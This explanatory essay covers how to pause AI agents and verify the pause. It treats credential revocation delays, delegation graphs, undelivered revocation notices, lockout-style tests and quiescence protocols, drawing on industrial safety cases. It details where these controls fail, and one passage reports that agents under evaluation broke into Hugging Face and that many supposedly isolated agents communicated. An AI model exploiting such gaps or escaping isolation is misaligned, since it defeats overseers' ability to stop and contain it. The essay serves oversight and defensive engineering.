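Many services use OAuth, a standard that gives a program limited access to an account without giving it the password. An authorisation server issues an access token, which the program sends with each request. The server often also issues a refresh token, which the program exchanges for a new access token when the old one expires. An API key is a simpler credential, a long secret string that usually works until someone cancels it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the revocation of API keys as manual and irregular.

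| Credential revoked | What stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Access token | Requests with that token, at services that learn of the revocation | The agent uses its refresh token to get another |
| Refresh token | The supply of new access tokens | Access tokens already issued, until they expire |
| API key | Every program that shares the key, including healthy ones | Jobs and credentials that someone created with the key |

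The standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) requires servers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens. When a server supports both, revoking a refresh token should also cancel the access tokens that came from the same permission. Servers may also cancel the refresh token when an access token is revoked, but this is optional, so an operator who can revoke only one should choose the refresh token.

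Under the standard, the server sends the same success reply whether it revokes a token or does not recognise it, because an invalid token is useless anyway. An operator who pastes in the wrong string therefore still sees a success reply. The server accepts a revocation request only from the program that received the token, so the operator needs that program's login details or a separate administrative control.

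### Why a revoked token can keep working

Some access tokens are only reference numbers. The service receiving one has to query the authorisation server for its permissions, so a revocation takes effect at the next request. Other tokens are self-contained. They list the permissions and expiry time, and carry a digital signature that the service can check by itself. This saves a query for every request, but a service that never queries the authorisation server cannot detect a revocation.

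A service can also check a token once and cache the result for reuse. If the token is then revoked, the service keeps accepting it until the cached result expires. Large providers face a similar delay because they copy permissions to many servers, and the copies take time to update. Lodderstedt and colleagues warn that a revocation may reach some servers before others. They tell providers to keep this delay short but set no limit.

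Delays in revoking credentials can matter a great deal for an agent, even when they would hardly matter for a person. In *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, Parakhin (2026) calculates that a fast agent could make about 6,000 unauthorised requests during a 60-second delay.

### Delays at Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft's Entra ID, which manages sign-ins for companies, issues self-contained access tokens that last an hour by default. Microsoft tried shorter lifetimes and found that they made its services less reliable without removing the risk. It now also notifies some services when an administrator disables an account or revokes its refresh tokens. *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), by the security company ERNW, tests this system.

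Amazon Web Services (AWS) issues temporary credentials that last between 15 minutes and 36 hours. According to AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials*, nobody can revoke these credentials, but AWS checks their permissions at every request. An operator can therefore make a credential useless by removing its permissions, as AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* explains.

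| What the operator does | How long the old access can last |
|---|---|
| Disables a Microsoft account, where the service gets no notices | Until the token expires, up to 90 minutes (ERNW) |
| Disables a Microsoft account, where the service gets notices | Up to 15 minutes (Microsoft); mostly between 10 seconds and 5 minutes in tests (ERNW) |
| Removes a Microsoft account from a group | Up to a day (Microsoft) |
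| Removes the permissions behind an AWS credential | A few minutes (AWS) |

ERNW's timings are a rough guide because they come from only three measurements for each combination of service and event. The coverage figures are firmer. Of the 740 Microsoft services whose tokens the researchers could read, 33 supported the notices. Even there, a program gets a revocable token only if it requests one, and Microsoft's own programs often did not. Revocable tokens can also last up to 28 hours, which makes a missed notice more serious. Seven of the 33 services issued tokens that lasted that long.

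An operator should also check whose account the agent is using. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, notes that agents often act under a person's identity, so that outside services cannot tell them from the person. Disabling that account would lock the person out too, and re-enabling it typically takes 15 minutes for Microsoft's SharePoint and Teams and 35 to 40 minutes for Exchange.

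AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes a button that revokes all the active sessions of a role, which is a set of permissions that programs can temporarily take on. The button adds a rule that blocks every session that began before the operator pressed it or within about 30 seconds afterwards. The rule does not affect later sessions, so if the invoice agent can still request a new one, it can resume work about half a minute later. To keep the agent paused, the operator has to deny the role's permissions until the pause ends or stop the agent from taking on the role. Either change needs care if other programs share the role.

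### What happens to the invoice agent's token

The invoice agent received a 60-minute access token at 01:30. Suppose the operator revokes both that token and the refresh token at 01:40, and the payment service has no fence. What happens next depends on how the payment service checks tokens:

- If it checks only the signature and expiry time, the token stays usable until 02:30. The 02:00 job can still pay suppliers with a copy.
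- If it receives revocation notices with a delay of up to 15 minutes, it refuses the token from 01:55 at the latest. That stops the 02:00 job, but the payment queued at 01:39 may already have gone.
- If it asks the authorisation server before every payment, it refuses both, provided that it also checks queued payments when it takes them from the queue.

If the operator had revoked only the access token, the 02:00 job could have used the refresh token to get a new access token, which the third kind of payment service would have accepted.

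### Credentials that come from other credentials

An agent can use one credential to obtain another, and the second may remain valid after the first stops working. The AWS security blog gives the example of an employee who signed in through their company's own identity system, received AWS credentials valid for up to 12 hours, and then left the company. Closing the employee's account in the company's system does not end the AWS session.

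Some newer token formats let the holder create a more limited token without contacting the issuer. An agent can use this to give a sub-agent access to one folder for ten minutes, for example. But the issuer may have no record of the new token, and the sub-agent may have created further tokens from it. South calls revocation in such chains "largely unsolved".

A service can also miss a revocation that happens partway through an operation. Zhu and Wang mention operations with a preparation step and a final step, where the service checks the token only during preparation. A bank that reserves money at 01:39 might still send it at 01:45, even if the token was revoked at 01:40.

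AWS offers a partial solution. An administrator can require each session to carry a label identifying who or what started it. The label cannot change, and it passes to any further sessions opened from that one. A rule that denies requests carrying the label then blocks the whole chain of sessions wherever the administrator has added the rule, even if nobody knows how many sessions exist.

### Credentials that expire quickly

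Short-lived credentials limit how long a paused agent keeps its access, even when no revocation notice reaches the service, because the service can check a token's expiry time itself. The operator only has to stop renewing the credentials and wait for them to expire.

*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) extends this to sub-agents. A sub-agent's credential works only while its parent regularly sends a signal, called a heartbeat, to prove it is running. When an operator freezes the parent, its sub-agents also lose access, including any the operator doesn't know about.

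A single lost message shouldn't cut off a healthy agent, so the system has to wait before treating a missing heartbeat as a stop. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a proposal for tracking whether agents are running, sets this wait at 2.5 heartbeat intervals, which allows for one lost signal and some network delay. The proposal covers status reports, but the same arithmetic would apply to credentials. With a heartbeat every 10 seconds, a stopped agent's sub-agents would keep their access for up to 25 seconds, and a network fault longer than that would cut off sub-agents that were working normally. With a heartbeat every minute, sub-agents could keep their access through a one-minute fault, but they would also keep it for up to 150 seconds after a stop.

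Every agent also comes to depend on the renewal server. If the server fails for longer than the waiting period, all the company's agents stop at once. An agent that only reads documents can probably tolerate this, but one halfway through a payment run may unexpectedly leave some suppliers paid and others not.

### Which agents should lose their authority

Several agents may share one sub-agent, so withdrawing one agent's permission should not always stop the sub-agent. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) represents delegation as a graph in which each agent is a point, and an arrow from one agent to another means the first has delegated authority to the second. The arrows begin at a root, such as a finance team, whose authority every service accepts. An agent has authority as long as at least one unbroken path leads to it from a root.

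Suppose the invoice agent and an audit agent both use the same document reader, which in turn uses an archive agent. Authority reaches the archive agent by two paths:

- finance team → invoice agent → document reader → archive agent
- finance team → audit agent → document reader → archive agent

The company now withdraws the invoice agent's delegation to the document reader. This breaks the first path, but the second is intact, so no agent should lose its authority. Software that cuts off everything below the withdrawn delegation would stop the document reader and the archive agent, and the audit would fail for no reason.

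In a second version there is no audit agent, and another company runs the archive agent:

- finance team → invoice agent → document reader → archive agent (other company)

Withdrawing the same delegation should now stop both the document reader and the archive agent, because neither has another source of permission. Software that works only within the first company would stop the document reader but not the archive agent.

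Under Liu and colleagues' rule, an agent loses its authority only if every path to it used the withdrawn delegation. The agents to cut off are reach(*G*) ∖ reach(*G* ∖ {*e*}), where *G* is the delegation graph, *e* is the withdrawn delegation, and reach(*G*) is the set of agents that a root's authority reaches. The subtraction leaves out agents that this authority still reaches without *e*.

The effects of several simultaneous withdrawals need to be calculated together. Suppose the company withdraws both the invoice agent's and the audit agent's delegations to the document reader. Either withdrawal alone would leave the document reader with authority from the other agent, but both together leave it with none. In random graphs, adding up the results of separate calculations missed at least one agent that had lost its authority in about 21 percent of such cases.

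To test the rule, the researchers ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, 20 times each. Thirteen of the 25 had an agent with more than one source of authority. In all 320 withdrawals where a shared agent had another valid source, their rule kept the agent running, while cutting the whole subtree stopped it. In all 880 cases where the revocation should have crossed the organisational boundary, stopping at the boundary missed agents. These results follow almost directly from the definitions, and the researchers built the workflows themselves. The tests therefore show that ordinary agent software can produce such graphs, but not how often companies have them.

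VERA's rule determines whether the document reader may work at all, but not which tasks it may do. If the invoice agent gave it a task at 01:39, the document reader could finish that task after the pause, because the audit agent's delegation keeps it active. The operator therefore still has to cancel the delegated task. Liu and colleagues note that authority tied to a particular path needs a different rule.

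VERA also does not deliver the revocation to anyone. Liu and colleagues suggest planning for damage of *v*(TTL + δ) before the revocation takes effect, where *v* is the rate at which an agent acts, TTL is the lifetime of its credential and δ is the delay in propagating the revocation. An agent that makes one payment every 10 seconds, with a two-minute credential and a 30-second delay, could make 15 payments after its authority should have ended.

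### When a revocation notice arrives but has no effect

Two of VERA's authors took up delivery in a second paper. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide a revocation into six stages:

1. The issuer records it.
2. The issuer's software queues a notice.
3. A receiving server acknowledges the notice.
4. The receiving server checks and stores it.
5. Every gateway, the program that allows or refuses an agent's tool calls, starts refusing and confirms this.
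6. No forbidden effect happens during a set observation period.

A system that reports success at the third or fourth stage can be wrong. To show this, the researchers set up 16 machines in Amazon's cloud. Eight were gateways, and two receiving servers each passed notices to four of them. Keycloak, an open-source identity server, issued the revocations. In the fault condition, a firewall rule blocked only the traffic from one receiving server to its four gateways. The researchers then sent 225 tool calls, each meant to create a file or a database row, and checked the file store and the database directly instead of trusting the gateways' replies.

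In every round, the blocked server acknowledged the notice and stored it, so Keycloak counted it as delivered, but the notice never reached the server's four gateways. All 112 calls that went through those gateways took effect, and the other four gateways refused the remaining 113. No call took effect with normal delivery or after the researchers removed the fault. They ran 30 rounds, then repeated the experiment on a second set of machines with identical results. The share of calls that took effect, nearly half, reflects how the researchers divided the calls between the servers. The experiment did not measure how often such a fault occurs.

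A live agent behaved similarly. The researchers gave an agent running GPT-4.1 mini ten file and database tasks, and revoked its access after its first tool call. When the revocation reached the gateways, the agent tried 31 more calls over 20 runs, and all of them failed. When the revocation did not reach the gateways, the agent made 344 more calls and caused 145 changes. The agent completed few of its tasks in any condition, so these results provide little evidence of how much a competent agent would do.

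Sending the notice through a second channel does not necessarily fix this. Keycloak can let servers request notices instead of waiting for them, but it had already marked this one as delivered and would not have sent it again. The operator needs a repair process that starts when a gateway fails to confirm the notice.

Instead of relying on notices, a gateway could check each call with the issuer and refuse it if it gets no answer. In a simulation of 1,000 gateways with a fifth of them cut off, these checks blocked a fifth of legitimate service and took 600 messages per gateway. Sending notices and having neighbouring gateways repair the gaps blocked no legitimate service, but took about eight messages and let through about one stale call per gateway. With half the gateways cut off, the repairs exceeded the study's message limit. For an agent that makes a few large payments a night, checking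 every call is probably still worth the extra messages and lost service.

### Suspended and retired identities

Revoking an agent's current credentials does not prevent it from getting new ones, as the AWS button shows. To keep the agent paused, the operator has to change the status of its identity, the record from which it gets its credentials. Surapani and colleagues propose four states: registered, active, suspended and retired. A suspended agent keeps its identity, owner and history, but it should receive no credentials. Retirement is permanent. They separate suspension from retirement so that people do not delete an identity when they mean to revoke its access, because deletion can also remove the records of what the agent did.

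If attackers have taken over an agent, South explains, revoking only its credentials is a mistake because the identity's registration and trusted connections remain, and someone could use them later. South recommends removing the identity from every connected system and safely transferring or closing anything it owned.

The company should suspend the invoice agent while an engineer repairs it. That way, the agent's scheduled jobs and sub-agents still have a known owner, and the company can issue new credentials when it restarts the agent. If the company decides to scrap the agent, it should deal with the remaining jobs and sub-agents and save the logs before retiring the identity.

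### How credentials resemble stored energy

An access token that is still valid after an agent is paused can be used to do harm, and a refresh token can be used to replace any access token the operator removes. The operator therefore suspends the identity and revokes the refresh token first, then deals with the access tokens, just as a worker shuts off a compressed air supply before releasing the air left in the line. If the operator waits for an access token to expire, it remains usable until then.

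Withdrawing an agent's credentials differs from bleeding trapped air out of a machine because people and programs can copy a credential. Trapped air is in one place and using it lowers the pressure, so a worker can release it and check that the gauge reads zero. Copies of a token can exist in a log file, a child process and another company's server at the same time, and after one is used the others still work. An operator who deletes every token on the agent's computer can't tell whether copies remain elsewhere, so the services that accept the token have to reject it.

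Engineers can make a credential run out with use, as stored energy does. South suggests limiting how many times an agent may use it. This works only if the service that accepts the credential keeps the count, because otherwise each copy of the credential would have its own count. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes keeping an agent's secret keys in hardware, with a separate key for each service, so that the agent cannot export them. An operator could then stop new uses of the keys by disabling that hardware, wherever the agent's other parts are running.

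## Checking that a paused agent can no longer act

After an operator freezes an agent and withdraws its credentials, someone has to check whether those steps worked. In lockout, this check is the last step before the repair begins, and NIOSH listed its absence as the failure in 7 percent of the maintenance deaths it reviewed. Industry has detailed rules for the check, and most have a close equivalent for software.

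### How workers test an isolated machine

OSHA's *The Control of Hazardous Energy* (2008), a manual for the agency's inspectors, distinguishes visual checks from tests. Workers look to see that every switch and valve is off, that the locks are on and that moving parts have stopped. Then they usually try to start the machine or measure its energy with an instrument. In most cases, they need a test to find out whether the procedure cut off the energy, because looking shows only whether people followed it.

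A machine's failure to start doesn't prove that its exposed electrical parts are safe to touch. A break in one part of a circuit can stop the machine from starting while the rest stays live. Current can also flow in from the far side of the circuit, or nearby wiring can induce a voltage. A qualified person therefore has to test the parts that workers will touch.

A broken voltmeter can also read zero on a live wire, so electricians use a live-dead-live test. They measure a source they know is live, then the isolated part, then the live source again. The last measurement shows that the tester did not fail partway through. OSHA requires this final check only above 600 volts. NFPA 70E, a US standard for electrical safety at work, requires a check before and after every test, as the trade magazine OHS (2020) explains.

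The instrument must also suit the type of energy being tested for. The Daily Reporter (2026) warns against using non-contact testers on systems below 1,000 volts, because these testers detect only alternating current and cannot read through a metal jacket.

Employers must include the test in their written procedure, and the test must suit the machine. OSHA's manual gives the example of a machine that has no start button and runs whenever it receives an electronic signal, so a general instruction to press the start button would not test it. In a 2003 case about another machine without an on/off switch, a federal review commission held that OSHA had not shown that a visual check alone was inadequate. OSHA told its inspectors that the ruling applied to the facts of that case.

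In a 2002 letter to an electricity company, OSHA explained that workers who leave their locks on between shifts don't normally have to verify the isolation again each day. But if energy can build up again, for instance because a valve leaks, they must keep checking even while the locks stay on.

On large jobs, one lead worker may verify the isolation for a group. The others still have the right to check for themselves, after attaching their own locks and before starting work. OSHA (1999) told an employer that it was not enough for workers to review the test results at a briefing and see that the group's lockbox was locked. It added that workers arriving for a new shift should not depend on checks by someone who has gone home.

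### When a status light counts as a test

In 2011 a safety consultant asked OSHA whether a worker could rely on an LED indicator to verify that a machine was isolated from its power supply. An electrician would wire the indicator to the machine's disconnect switch, and it would light up if any of the supply wires were live.

OSHA said that the device, if correctly installed and maintained, could serve only as an extra sign that the switch was open. Verification requires the worker to do something, such as trying to start the machine. For electrical work, the worker must also test the parts they will touch. A test elsewhere could miss current from another source or fail to reveal that the worker had opened the switch for the wrong circuit.

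People can also misread a working light. OSHA's manual describes a janitorial worker who propped open the door of a hospital laundry dryer and climbed in to clean it. The open door turned on an error light at the control panel, but a coworker misinterpreted it and restarted the system. A load of wet laundry knocked the prop away, the dryer started with the worker trapped inside, and the worker died.

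Since 2018, NFPA 70E has accepted one kind of permanently installed device as a test. SMC Electric (2018), an equipment supplier, lists the conditions, which also make a good standard for the page that tells an operator whether an agent is paused:

| What the installed tester must do | What an agent's status page would have to do |
|---|---|
| Test the conductors at the point of work | Send test requests to the services where the agent causes effects |
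| Test every conductor against the others and against ground | Try every service and every kind of credential the agent had |
| Prove itself on a known voltage source before and after the test | Show, before and after, that it can recognise a credential that still works |
| Carry a certification for this purpose | Pass an independent check that it reports failures correctly |

A page that shows "paused" only because somebody pressed the pause button meets none of these conditions. It is arguably a worse indicator than the LED on the disconnect switch, which at least measures voltage. Even a page that met all four conditions might not satisfy everyone. For electrical equipment, The Daily Reporter notes that some companies require a check with a portable tester after the check with the installed one.

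### Testing a paused agent

An operator can read an agent's settings to check that its identity is suspended, its schedule is off and its process list is empty. To test these controls, the operator has to attempt something the agent could do before the pause. For the invoice agent, that could be a payment of one cent to the company's own account, which does no harm if the pause has failed and the payment goes through. The Tennessee mixer death shows why the test action should be harmless, since a start test is dangerous if the machine can hurt someone when it starts.

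A live-dead-live version would have three steps:

1. Send the payment from a separate test account that the pause does not affect. The payment service should accept it.
2. Send the same kind of payment with the invoice agent's old credential. The service should refuse it.
3. Repeat the first step, which should succeed again.

If the first or third payment fails, the refusal in the second step doesn't show that the pause worked, because the service may be down. Each payment also needs its own key, or the service may refuse the second one as a duplicate, which the operator could mistake for a successful pause. It also helps to check the stated reason for the refusal.

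The test should follow the same route as a real payment. A balance request would be safer, but the service may check it differently from a payment. The operator also has to send the test to the payment service, not to the server that issues credentials, because that server can record a revocation as delivered before every gateway enforces it, as Liu and colleagues found.

When a service has several gateways, one refused request may not show that the paused agent is locked out. If half the gateways still accept the old credential and each request reaches one at random, the chance that five requests in a row are all refused is (1/2)⁵, or about 3 percent. Testing each gateway separately is more reliable.

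The operator can then try to start the agent in the usual ways, such as running its start command or sending a test event to its webhook. It makes sense to do this after the payment test, so that if the agent does start, it cannot pay anyone.

A paused agent can regain authority, for instance if the operator has missed a refresh token. Repeating the tests at regular intervals would help catch this, as would a test just after 02:00, when the payment job was due. The operator can also check whether the identity server has issued the agent any credentials since the pause began.

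Each engineer working on the agent should be able to run these tests. Someone who takes over at 06:00 should run them again instead of relying on a message from the night shift. At a power station, the equivalent check can mean walking to dozens of valves, which is why OSHA lets a lead worker do it for the group. Software tests take seconds, so engineers have less reason to skip them.

### An independent verifier

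A shutdown program cannot reliably check its own work, because if its records omit a sub-agent, it will neither stop that sub-agent nor detect that it is still running. Lu therefore gives the check to an independent verifier, which collects evidence, runs extra tests where necessary and compares the results with criteria set in advance. The verifier records what it checked, the evidence it found and any questions it could not settle. If someone changes the relevant settings, it has to check again.

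The verifier can be less capable than the agent. A simple program can check whether a process is running or a network connection is open without knowing how to do the agent's task. Lu calls this solve-verify asymmetry and notes that it does not apply to every safety question. For example, it is much harder to check whether a saved note will lead a restarted agent to repeat a payment than to check whether a process has ended.

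Lu would also have the verifier test any restriction that people rely on. If evaluators allow an agent to do something risky because it has no access to live systems, the verifier should check that it has none. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, by the evaluator METR (August 2026), found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated. Anyone who paused one of them and trusted its isolation would have missed whatever it had passed to the others.

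A successful result covers only the conditions the verifier checked, and it is only as reliable as the evidence the verifier used. Lu describes the verifier as a design pattern and reports no tests of it, so its error rate is unknown.

### Why three successful steps can miss a payment

A refused test payment shows the operator that the payment service rejects new requests under the old authority, but the test does not cover payments the service has already accepted. In September 2026, Zhu and Wang published a method for closing this gap. It starts from their counterexample, in which a queued message takes effect even though the cancellation, token revocation and process exit all succeeded.

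In the full version, teams A and B share the remote worker that collects the message. The message is part of team A's work, which also includes a reservation at a provider, like money a bank sets aside for a payment. After an operator shuts that work down, the worker can still carry out the reserved action.

If the worker keeps running, it could use team B's permission to finish team A's job. Shutting it down would prevent that, but would also stop team B's work, which nobody wanted to pause. A sound check therefore has to trace one source of authority through every system it reached, without including unrelated work.

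### Root-scoped quiescence, step by step

Zhu and Wang call the source of authority a root. In the invoice example, the root is the finance team's permission for the agent to pay suppliers and have emails sent to them, which is currently in epoch 7. Root-scoped quiescence means that this permission, as it stood in epoch 7, can produce no further effect. The protocol for establishing it works like this:

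1. Make the cut. A protected ledger retires epoch 7 and moves the permission to epoch 8. In the same operation it fixes a list of the systems to check and a list of the messages sent under epoch 7 that are still unaccounted for. From then on, nobody can issue or delegate authority under epoch 7, but work that already has it can continue.
2. Find the work that depends on epoch 7. Each task has a record of the permission it runs under. A task that could also run under another valid permission may continue, but only after a fresh authorisation decision switches it over, with the same remaining work and no wider effects.
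3. Install a fence at each provider. The provider learns of the cut and starts refusing requests under epoch 7. It must produce a receipt for anything it accepted before its fence took effect.
4. Account for messages in transit. Every message on the ledger's list needs one recorded outcome: a listed system accepted it, a fence refused it, or it expired under an enforced deadline.
5. Collect signed reports. Each provider reports that its fence is working, what work remains open, and which messages it sent and received. A report can rely only on evidence recorded before the provider signed it.
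6. Combine the reports into a verdict.

The cut stops old authority from spreading, but a payment can still go through until the payment service's fence is in place. The service's own log determines whether a payment came before or after the fence, so the service's clock doesn't need to match the ledger's.

VERA, Liu and colleagues' method for withdrawing delegations, left open what happens to the invoice agent's task when the audit agent keeps the shared document reader active. The second step helps with this because Zhu and Wang's protocol tracks the task as well as the reader. The reader can keep working for the audit agent, but the invoice agent's task must end unless the audit agent's permission covers it and the authorisation rules allow the task to switch to that permission. If a task needs both permissions, losing either one stops it.

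### Accounting for messages in transit

The fourth step comes from distributed termination detection, the older problem of telling whether a computation spread over many computers has finished. It has finished when every process is idle and no message that could wake one is still in transit.

Checking each computer in turn can miss work that is about to start. For example, computer P may report that it is idle while a message it sent is still travelling to computer Q. Q also reports that it is idle, because the message hasn't arrived. Both reports are true, but Q will start work when the message arrives. Edsger Dijkstra and Carel Scholten published an early solution in 1980. In their method, each process acknowledges the messages it receives, and reports back to the process that first activated it only when its own work and all the work it handed on have finished. Other methods count the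 messages sent and received.

Zhu and Wang match individual messages, so that an error in one place cannot cancel out an error in another. Let *T* be the messages on the ledger's list at the cut, *S* the messages that senders report and *R* the messages for which receivers report a final outcome. The check requires

*S* = *T* = *R*,

with every message appearing exactly once. If one payment request disappeared and the queue recorded another twice, the totals would agree but the lists would not.

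Pausing an agent also differs from waiting for a computation to finish. Every process may be idle while a job is still scheduled for 02:00, so idle processes don't prove that the agent is paused. An agent can also be fully paused while a shared worker is busy with somebody else's work.

### The three verdicts in the invoice example

The verdict is *quiescent* if every listed system has supplied complete, consistent evidence and nothing remains open. It is *not quiescent* if there is evidence that particular work is still live or that an effect was accepted after a fence, even if other evidence is missing. It is *indeterminate* if nobody has found live work but some evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory.

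Suppose the company wants to check whether the paused invoice agent's permission can still lead to payments or to emails to suppliers. It lists the payment service, the scheduler and the sub-agent's provider, whose own mail system sends the emails. The cut happens at 01:40:00, and the payment service's fence takes effect five seconds later. This time the operator forgets the 02:00 job.

| System | Evidence at 01:45 | Status |
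|---|---|---|
| Payment service | The fence is working, and it refused the queued payment at 01:41 | Closed |
| Scheduler | The 02:00 payment job is still on | Live |
| Sub-agent's provider | The task is marked as cancelled, with no evidence about emails | Unknown |

At 01:45 the verdict is "not quiescent" because a job is still scheduled for 02:00. The operator turns the job off at 01:46, and the scheduler confirms it. The verdict then becomes "indeterminate" because the sub-agent might still send an email. At 01:55 the provider supplies a signed record showing that the sub-agent sent one email at 01:42, that the provider's fence took effect at 01:43, and that no work from the task remains. With a receipt for that email, the verdict is "quiescent".

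The final verdict can be "quiescent" even if some actions went through after the operator pressed pause. If the payment service had taken the payment from its queue at 01:40:03, two seconds before its fence, the supplier would have received the money and the verdict could still have been the same. To find out what happened after the pause, an engineer needs to read the receipts.

Neither of the other verdicts can change to quiescent because of a timeout, repeated attempts, a majority vote or the agent's own statement that it has stopped. An engineer who gets an indeterminate verdict should assume that the sub-agent is still working, just as electricians treat equipment as live until somebody has shown otherwise.

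### How the protocol performed in tests

Zhu and Wang tested their protocol on 17 cases. Some compared what happens to a late effect under different kinds of stop. A separate worker program first confirmed that it had scheduled the effect. It then received a cancellation, acknowledged it and attempted the effect anyway. Only the other measures varied:

| Measures taken | What happened to the late effect |
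|---|---|
| Cancellation only | Accepted in both cases |
| Cancellation and a cut, without a fence | Accepted in the one case |
| Cancellation, a cut and a fence | Refused in both cases |

The order of events was otherwise the same, so the fence must have caused the refusals. It also worked after the researchers restarted the system, and against a process that had loaded its data before the cut. The remaining cases covered missing evidence, unfinished work, messages in transit and attempts to misuse permissions or records.

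All 17 cases had the expected outcome. Six ended as quiescent, three as not quiescent and two as indeterminate. The others tested the cancellation baseline or individual rules. A second program, which shared no code with the first, checked the records of all 17 cases and got the same results.

The researchers then altered the records in 44 ways, for example by moving a message to after the cut, and the second program rejected all 44 altered versions. After each change, they recalculated the digital fingerprints that would normally reveal tampering, so the program had to detect it from inconsistencies in the events themselves.

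The tests used no real providers. The effects were entries in a local log, and names such as MCP and A2A only labelled the kind of system each test imitated. The results are good evidence that the software follows its own rules in these cases, but they don't show that a bank or another company's agent service could supply the evidence the protocol needs. Zhu and Wang also prove that the protocol never wrongly reports quiescence, but the proof depends on nine assumptions, including complete records and fences that work correctly.

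### Providers that offer no evidence

Some providers may give customers no way to list unfinished work, refuse old requests or confirm that a task has ended. Zhu and Wang prove that there is no reliable way to tell whether such a provider has stopped.

In the invoice example, the provider could return the message "cancelled" both when the sub-agent has finished and when the provider still holds a delayed instruction that will send an email next week. A checker that sees the same evidence in both cases must give the same answer. If it answers "quiescent", it is wrong in the second case, and if it never does, it misses the first, where the agent has stopped. Choosing at random would not help, because the odds of each answer would be the same in both cases, so the only safe verdict is "indeterminate".

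Waiting solves the problem only if something limits how long the instruction can last. A provider could help by enforcing an expiry time, refusing work from old epochs or giving trustworthy reports of what work remains. The customer could also look for independent evidence of the instruction's effects. A company that expects to pause its agents should ask about these features before it delegates work to a provider.

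Because the check is this strict, the company will never get a positive verdict for a pause if a listed provider stays unreachable or never offers evidence. Many current agents would probably have this problem, because the protocols they use to delegate work guarantee only an attempt to cancel it.

### Effects that nobody listed

A quiescent verdict covers only the listed systems and effects. In the example, the company listed payments and supplier emails but not changes to invoice files. The verdict would still be correct even if the agent's child process kept overwriting those files afterward.

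Physical isolation can also be incomplete. In February 2001, workers at a steel plant in Chesterton, Indiana, were preparing to remove a cracked valve from a gas line. They flushed the pipes with nitrogen to clear leftover chemicals. They did not know that a 300-foot section lay three feet lower than the rest, and a dangerous mixture stayed trapped there. When they cleaned the pipes with steam, the mixture heated and burst the line. The resulting fire killed two people and injured four.

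The low section had two drains the workers could have used. According to OSHA, federal investigators concluded that the accident would probably not have happened if the procedure had required workers to study the pipe drawings and walk the whole line. The equivalent check for an agent is to compare the list with its actual network connections, credentials and past tool calls. This can reveal a route the agent has used, but may miss one it hasn't tried.

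The list also goes out of date whenever someone gives the agent a new tool. Under Zhu and Wang's protocol, a change to the list requires a new cut and new evidence, so an engineer who connects another service during the repair cannot rely on the earlier verdict.

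## Choosing a safe state to stop in

An agent that can no longer act may still have stopped at a bad moment. The Oregon millwright died because a coworker released the air holding up a roll, although nobody had started a machine. According to OSHA's technical manual on robots, a robot arm can also lose pressure and drop onto a worker if a hydraulic line leaks or bursts.

A safe state is one that a machine or agent can stay in for the whole pause without causing harm, so whether a state is safe depends on how long the pause lasts. If an operator freezes the invoice agent while it is updating the accounts, the agent may keep a software lock on those records, which forces other programs to wait. A ten-second wait at night is harmless, but if the freeze lasts until 09:00, the finance staff may be unable to work.

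### Orderly shutdown and live pipelines

The lockout standard requires an orderly shutdown in which workers follow each machine's own procedure, so somebody has to work out in advance how to stop it safely.

OSHA also exempts one kind of job that workers do without shutting the system down. In a hot tap, they weld a connection onto a pipe, vessel or tank that is still under pressure, often to add or replace a section of pipeline without interrupting the supply of gas, water or steam. The exemption applies to pressurised pipelines in transmission and distribution systems, and the employer must demonstrate three things:

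1. Continuity of service is essential.
2. Shutting down the system is impractical.
3. Workers follow documented procedures and use special equipment that gives them proven, effective protection.

A company that wants to repair an agent without pausing it could apply the same test. The invoice agent wouldn't meet the first condition, because suppliers can wait until morning. An agent that directs ambulances might meet the first condition but not the second, because the company could run a replacement while engineers repair the original. A gas company can't easily run a replacement pipeline, so the exception probably applies less often in software.

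### Immediate and controlled stops

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into three categories. Each has a rough equivalent for agents:

| Category | What happens to the machine | Closest equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The power goes off immediately | Killing the agent's processes |
| 1 | The controls bring the machine to a standstill, then the power goes off | Finishing the current step, then freezing the agent and withdrawing its credentials |
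| 2 | The controls bring the machine to a standstill, and the power stays on | Using the framework's pause command, which leaves the credentials in place |

According to the *Glossary* of Universal Robots, a robot-arm maker, each joint brakes as fast as it can in a category 0 stop, so the arm may leave its programmed path. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on its path until it stands still. The company's robots use category 0 when they exceed a safety limit or when a safety-related part of the control system has a fault. A controlled stop needs working controls, just as an agent can finish its step properly only if it and its framework are working.

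Even an immediate stop takes time, so Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns readers to keep people away from a machine while it coasts down. Kollmorgen, which makes motors and drives, tells machine builders to choose the stop category through a risk evaluation and to give category 0 priority. *Stop Category*, by the sensor maker wenglor, says that categories 0 and 1 are acceptable when someone is in danger but category 2 is only for changing the operating mode, so by that standard a framework's pause command is not an emergency stop.

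Under the European Union's machinery regulation, an emergency stop must halt the hazardous process as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks". A machine doesn't need an emergency stop if having one would not reduce the danger, for instance because it would not shorten the stopping time. The regulation also prohibits a machine from dropping what it is holding when its power fails. Engineers can meet that requirement with a gripper that stays closed without power. They can similarly design each step an agent takes so that an interruption leaves nothing harmful behind.

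### A driverless car that moved after stopping

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. According to the investigation report that Cruise (2024) made public, the car hit her, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it began to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

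The car was pulling over to reach a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Exponent, an engineering firm that analysed the accident for Cruise, found that the software had misclassified a frontal collision as a side impact. The car would have made an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but it was supposed to pull over into the outermost lane after a side impact. It was already in that lane, but an error in its map made the software reject the position.

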